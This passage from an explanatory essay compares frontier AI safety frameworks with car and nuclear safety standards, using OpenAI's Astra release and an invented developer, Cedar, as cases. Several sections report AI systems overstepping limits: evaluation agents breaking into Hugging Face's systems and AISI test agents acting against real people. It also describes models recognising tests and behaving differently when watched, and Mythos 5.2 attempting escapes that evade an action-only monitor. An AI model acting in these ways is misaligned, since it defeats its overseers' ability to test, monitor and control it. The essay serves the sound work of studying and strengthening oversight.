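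Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, tested how much the frameworks commit companies to. They took practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, turned them into 65 weighted criteria, and scored twelve companies on each. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

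| Area | Median | Best practice from any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown hazards, which ISO 21448 requires of carmakers. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

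The percentages depend on the benchmark, which comes from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also helped do the scoring. Someone who gave less weight to aviation practice would get different totals. The study also scored written commitments, so a company that worked carefully but wrote little would do badly. The comparison between companies is more useful than the totals because, on many points, a competitor had already published a stronger commitment, which makes it harder to argue that such commitments are impractical.

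The ranking is out of date because the study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google added its tracked levels. Anthropic's lead rested partly on having a risk officer. The company has kept that post but dropped its promise to pause regardless of competitors.

### The first model at a Critical threshold

OpenAI's strictest rule had its first real test in summer 2026. Agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems. Around the same time, it was assessing a new model, Astra.

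| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

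The early warning was a good use of the threshold. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) while the result was still uncertain, and it also tightened its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

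OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for releasing the Astra model. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. With its safeguards switched off, Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

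Those are large improvements, but the announcement gives no passing score for either test. An 8.5% failure rate could be acceptable if other filters catch the failures, and OpenAI did add such filters and limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The bait test has a different weakness, because a model could pass it by detecting the trap.

The threshold delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning and two days after formally rating it Critical. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which was not foreseen in any threshold. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached a Critical level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described that update as future work. In a single announcement, it then explained which dangers a Critical model's safeguards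 must cover and declared Astra's sufficient.

Publishing a requirement together with the result is a weak control, for the same reason that a shuttle maker shouldn't choose its limit after seeing the night tests. OpenAI may have fixed the requirement internally weeks earlier, but outsiders can't tell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, so a standard written in advance would have mattered most for this release.

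OpenAI has since proposed a stricter rule for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

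### Models held back from the public

In the same month, on 30 September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and give access only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model against the company's framework and includes a section on trusted access. The framework allows this kind of partial release because Google considers the scope of a deployment, among other factors, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

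Although their frameworks differ widely, OpenAI and Google each delayed or restricted a model in August and September 2026 without abandoning it. OpenAI limited only Astra's most advanced cyber functions, while Google kept all of Argon from the public.

Anthropic's policy allows a similar decision. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause development or release even if none of its commitments about competitors applied. The policy sets no measurable condition for starting or ending such a pause, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could hold a model back without waiting for a threshold and end the pause when they thought the model was safe enough.

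### Outside assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI both give outsiders a role in checking their work, but neither company's framework gives them the power to stop a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has third parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it decides that the release warrants testing and suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

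Anthropic's policy contains a more detailed procedure for outside review of the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. It is required only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company. They receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. A critical review could embarrass the company into changing course, but the model may already be in use by then. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

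Early review matters because a company can overlook gaps in its own checks. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools only after the Hugging Face break-in.

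## Applying the car standards' methods to frontier AI

A developer called Cedar is about to release a general-purpose model. One of its engineers points out that someone with no hacking skills could use the model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Cedar has to decide whether this hazard blocks the release, and its engineers try the car industry's methods. Cedar and its figures are invented.

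### Rating the attack like a brake failure

The engineers start with severity, exposure and controllability, the three ratings in ISO 26262. If the hospital diverts ambulances and a patient dies on the longer drive, the attack gets S3, the highest severity class. It would also get S3 if the model helped criminals close 200 hospitals in a week, because the scale has no class above a fatal injury. That is adequate for car crashes, which seldom involve more than a few vehicles. An attack that emptied thousands of bank accounts without injuring anyone would be S0 and need only ordinary quality management. Cedar could fix these problems by adding classes for financial damage and for larger numbers of victims.

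Exposure is harder to fix. A typical user of Cedar's model never attacks a hospital, so the engineers might choose E1, the class for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. But if the model handles a billion conversations a day and one in a million involves someone planning an attack, that is a thousand such conversations a day. Exposure ratings also assume that how often a situation arises doesn't depend on how well the product handles it. Rain is equally likely whether a car's cameras are good or bad, but an attacker can pick the model with the weakest safeguards and strike on a public holiday, when the hospital has few IT staff on duty.

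The engineers choose C3 for controllability, because Cedar would need strong evidence to claim that even 90% of hospitals would cope. The patient in the ambulance can do nothing about the attack. The hospital's IT staff may be able to disconnect the network or restore records from backups, but the attacker, unlike a failed brake, can watch what they do and change tactics.

With severity set at S3 and controllability at C3, the rating depends entirely on exposure, the scale that fits the hazard worst. E1 gives ASIL A and E4 gives ASIL D. Even an ASIL D rating would be little help to Cedar in deciding what to do next, because the methods the standard lists for that level, such as comparing code with its design model, have no agreed equivalent for a neural network.

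### The car industry's own method for attackers

Carmakers, too, use a different method for deliberate attacks. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car security standard, engineers rate an attack's impact and its feasibility. The impact criteria derive from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), but they cover financial, operational and privacy damage as well as safety. Feasibility, which measures how hard the attack is, replaces ISO 26262's exposure rating.

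*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) gives an example scale from the standard's annex. Engineers give points for each obstacle the attacker faces, so a low total means an easy attack. Cedar's engineers might score the ransom attack like this.

| Obstacle | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
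| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 24, low feasibility | 2, high feasibility |

This captures the engineer's worry much better than exposure does. But Cedar's safeguards barely change the score. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, and several hours for a later generation. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. On the annex scale, both times are within a day, so both score zero. If only an expert could find the bypass, the total would rise to 8, which still means high feasibility, and it would drop back to 2 once somebody posted the bypass online. Breier and Hou describe the same drop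 for attacks on car hardware, where the first attacker may need months but later attackers need only the published procedure.

They also found that one hardware attack could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on what the engineers assumed about the attacker and published knowledge. Part of their remedy would suit Cedar well. Engineers give a component no credit for resisting an attack until they have the required evidence. Cedar would likewise assume that its safeguards fail until skilled people have tried to break them.

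Those people should also look for the easiest way in. Researchers used a debugging, updating or similar mechanism in seven of ten published attacks on car components, and they attacked a cryptographic computation in only four. Months of testing the refusals in Cedar's chat window would prove little if programmers could reach the same model through a less protected interface.

### Estimating the damage

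Cedar could skip the classes and estimate the damage directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors and compares the result with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI.

| Factor | Without AI | With Cedar's model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the attack | 100 | 300 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 20 |
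| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $900 million |

The damage rises ninefold even though no factor more than triples. Frontier safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, and a test of the model's hacking ability provides little information about the first two rows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) criticises the use of these thresholds as a proxy for risk, because they show that harm is possible but not how likely or severe it is. If every hospital improved its backups, the risk would fall but the threshold would not change. Developers also find it hard to justify a safeguard when they haven't estimated the harm it prevents. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable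 and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

A capability threshold is practical because a company can test a capability before release, while nobody can know in advance how many attackers there will be next year. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates on one scenario and used language models to simulate experts for the rest. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The estimated risk was higher with AI in seven of nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Cedar could use the method now to find out where its own experts disagree, but setting a pass mark in dollars would be premature.

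### Three million clean trials

ISO 21448 offers another method, which pairs an acceptance criterion with a validation target. Cedar might set the criterion that its model gives real help with an attack in fewer than one in a million requests. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure, according to the mileage formula.

Cedar could run three million short prompts fairly quickly, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle than it is for a carmaker. Longer tasks are more expensive. If each trial takes an AI agent two hours, three million trials take six million hours, or 25 days with 10,000 agents running at once. A person or program also has to grade the results, and if the grader misses half the failures, the test needs twice as many trials.

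Modest tests are enough to rule out common failures. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 prompts with no harmful responses can rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, and one well-known public test set has 520 prompts. But suppose Cedar wants to know whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. The 520 prompts would produce no harmful responses 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower, so that result would do little to distinguish the two rates. With 100,000 prompts, the same problem arises for rates below about 1 in 70,000.

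A bigger difficulty is deciding what the one in a million is a fraction of. The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the requests that the model will receive after release, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. They change the wording after each refusal, and they can reuse and share any wording that works. According to *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), ordinary sampling may never reveal an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute rigorous bounds on the chance of a harmful answer, but only for one given prompt, so the bounds don't cover the different prompt that an attacker will write.

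It makes more sense to count a skilled team's whole attempt to break the model as one trial. Suppose the team succeeds against 90% of weakly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones. Kaur shows that one failed attempt by this team gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. If the team also broke 85% of the well-protected models, its failure would be very weak evidence that a model is well protected, so a high success rate doesn't prove that a test is good. Cedar could estimate the team's success rate against weakly protected models by giving it models with deliberately weakened safeguards. The rate against well-protected models is harder to estimate, because nobody has a model they know is well protected.

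### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a car, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure.

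A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, and Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether it acts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. These audits tested alignment, so they do not show that models refuse hackers more firmly when they suspect a test. If Cedar's model did, tests would overstate how well its safeguards work.

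More trials would not solve this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Cedar's model refuses only because it recognises tests. If that is the case, it would refuse in all three million trials, so a perfect record of refusals cannot reduce that 10%. The trials are not independent, because the model's strategy would determine the result of every one.

The car industry has had a similar problem. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them, and European regulators now also measure emissions on the road. Cedar could likewise release its model to a few customers first and examine it in real use.

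But monitoring real use is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网, in a simulation with the weakest protections, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Testers had switched off the model's safeguards, but it still refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs.

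### Comparing a model with its rivals

Cedar might argue that its release would change little because criminals can already get similar help from a rival's model. This is an argument from marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats heightened marginal risk as one feature of the hazards that belong in a framework. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to measure. Comparing the hospital shuttle with the minibus it replaces follows the same logic.

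The minibus's risk stays the same when another company launches a shuttle, but the baseline for AI can rise with each new model. Suppose attackers using 2023 tools succeed 20 times a year, and each new model raises that number by 10% over the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten models the attackers succeed 52 times a year. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide this kind of growth across the industry.

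In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred, openly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. To make this argument, Cedar would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own but has weaker safeguards, and much of the evidence is confidential. Even then, lowering Cedar's safeguards could add to the total risk if attackers combined the two models, using each for the steps it does best.

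Overlapping risks can make each developer's share look tiny. Suppose three developers each release a model with an independent 80% chance of enabling a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, but each developer can say that withdrawing its model would reduce this by only 3.2 percentage points. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to marginal risk as an institution for a similar reason, which is that it can justify a total risk nobody should accept.

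A fixed baseline would help. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Cedar should publish both comparisons, so that readers can see that the tenth release adds 10% to the current number of attacks and that the total is 160% above the 2023 level. Publishing both would not settle whether Cedar should hold its model back, since attackers might use the rival's instead.

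### Methods that do carry over

Several of the car industry's procedures transfer well to frontier AI because they do not depend on knowing how often attackers will strike, although the industry's numbers transfer badly. Cedar could write these procedures into its framework as requirements.

| Method | Possible wording in Cedar's framework |
|---|---|
| Written scope exclusions | This framework does not cover fraud with cloned voices. The head of user safety shall manage it under the misuse policy |
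| Criteria fixed before testing | Cedar shall lodge the pass mark with the assessor before the first test |
| Independent assessment with power to refuse | Cedar shall not release a model without the assessor's signature |
| Recorded dissent | The release record shall contain every written objection and the decision-maker's reply |
| Revision after incidents | Within 30 days of a serious incident, Cedar shall publish what it will change in this framework |

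Cedar should state its exclusions explicitly, as the car standards do, but choose them carefully. ISO's SOTIF standard excludes deliberate abuse, and if Cedar did the same, its framework would not cover the ransom attack. Each exclusion also needs an owner. Otherwise, there may be no team that has to assess it, as with the taped road sign. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on considerations outside the scope of its misalignment assessment and another on thresholds that have changed since the previous report. Both sections make omissions easier to find.

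To set the pass mark, Cedar could recruit 50 people with no hacking experience, give them the model and a copy of a hospital network, and decide beforehand to block the release if anyone succeeds within a week. If nobody does, Cedar can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such people would succeed. It therefore needs a safety margin, which Apollo Research (2026) points out is required by the EU's code of practice when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, Cedar could give the participants expert coaching and still require that none succeed. Giving the pass mark to an assessor in advance would keep it from rivals and prevent Cedar from choosing it after seeing the results, which was the weakness in OpenAI's handling of Astra.

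Independence would be the hardest part for Cedar. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many early AI audits that companies called external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and might have been able to block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a legal right to publish, and lists from which a regulator assigns assessors in rotation. Assessors also need deeper access to the model, because testing only its outputs can miss risks that such access would reveal. Because so few organisations can do this work, giving the assessor a veto over release could cause long delays. The framework should therefore set the assessor a deadline and let the board overrule a refusal only if it publishes its reasons. If Cedar were a large developer under California's SB 53, releasing a model without either the assessor's signature or the board's published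 reasons would break its own framework and could lead to a fine.

Recording dissent takes almost no effort, and standards bodies already do something similar in their ballots. At Cedar, a security engineer who thought the 50-person trial was too easy would write this down, and the executive who signs the release would have to respond. If criminals later used the model in the way the engineer had described, Cedar would know whose judgement to consult next time. Staff will object in writing only if it doesn't damage their careers, so objections should go to the assessor as well as the executive.

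AISI has shown how revision after an incident can work. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on each change on 1 October, when AISI was resuming most of its evaluations. Cedar could follow the same sequence for a released model. ISO's five-year reviews would be far too slow on their own, but a fixed annual review would still catch problems that cause no incident.

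### Whether to standardise now

Cedar could adopt these procedures voluntarily, but its rivals could decline to. A standard would make them the norm across the industry. The main argument for writing one soon is that waiting for a disaster would mean acting only after serious harm. Kaur compares AI testing with early drug approvals, which treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for larger trials with plans registered in advance. A common standard would also let outsiders compare developers, and it would make it harder for a developer to excuse weak safeguards by saying a rival's are worse.

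Opponents can reply that a committee might standardize methods that do not work yet, and they can point to the car industry's security standard. Breier and Hou show that two of the three example scales in its annex rate every attack needing physical access as very low in feasibility, whatever the component, although researchers have carried out such attacks on real car parts. The annex is not binding, so companies may use something better, but a ready-made scale from ISO is convenient and easy to defend to an auditor. A frontier AI standard that turned Murray and colleagues' dollar estimates into a pass mark would do more harm, because it would bind companies to numbers that the researchers themselves do not trust.

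The second objection is that early rules favour large companies. They can afford to send engineers to every drafting meeting, and a $10 million test hurts a start-up more than it hurts Google. A committee could also write monitoring requirements that are impossible for developers of downloadable models, who do not see how people use their models. The cost argument is weaker if the standard applies only to frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. Lodging a pass mark and recording objections would be cheap for anyone. The argument about downloadable models is stronger, and a committee should let their developers meet the same limit by other means. But a developer that can never recall its model has more reason than Cedar to pass a demanding test before release.

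Having no standard also favours large companies, since each now writes its own rules. The methods also differ in maturity. Ziosi and colleagues separate problems on which experts lack consensus from those on which experts agree but companies fail to act. The first group includes how deep outside assessors' access should be and how to make risk models comprehensive. The second includes applying acceptance criteria consistently and making assessors properly independent.

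A committee could therefore start with a short standard that requires the procedures in Cedar's table, and publish test methods separately as guidance. ISO took a similar approach in 2019 with its first SOTIF document, which was mostly guidance and could last at most six years. ChatGPT has existed for only four years, so guidance on testing frontier models should expire much sooner, perhaps after 18 months.
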